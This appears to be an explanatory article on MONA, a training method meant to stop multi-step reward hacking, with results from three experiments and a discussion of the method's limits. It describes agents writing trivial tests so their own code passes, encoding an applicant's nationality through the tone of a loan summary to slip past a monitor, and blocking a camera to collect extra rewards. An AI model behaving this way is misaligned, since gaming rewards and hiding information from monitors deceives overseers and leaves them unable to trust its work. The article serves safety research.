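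In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests and then code that passed them but did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the test-writing step with the reward for the code. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the thorough tests.

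In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect the results.

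The third experiment was a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes for two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the published results for agents trained with PPO. In those results, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time. MONA with ideal approval never did, and 99.9% of its episodes showed the intended behaviour.

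These tasks demonstrate the mechanism well, but the researchers designed each one to contain a trick that needs several steps. MONA doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. There is also no general proof that a shorter horizon is safer or that a longer one earns more. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent looking one step ahead gets a return of 91 and one looking two steps ahead gets −91.

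The main drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it will usually earn less measured reward than one trained on the full return, and is unlikely to find good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

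Good approval may also be hard to obtain. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the grid world with a learned estimate. The best version never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original work, so too little training may explain the low success rate. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has had little chance to learn to block the camera.

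Approval based on what actually happens next can still reward the wrong behaviour. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. A surrogate index carries the same risk if it uses early results that the agent can influence. The overseer could predict those results before the agent acts, but the index would then rest on judgement instead of measurement.
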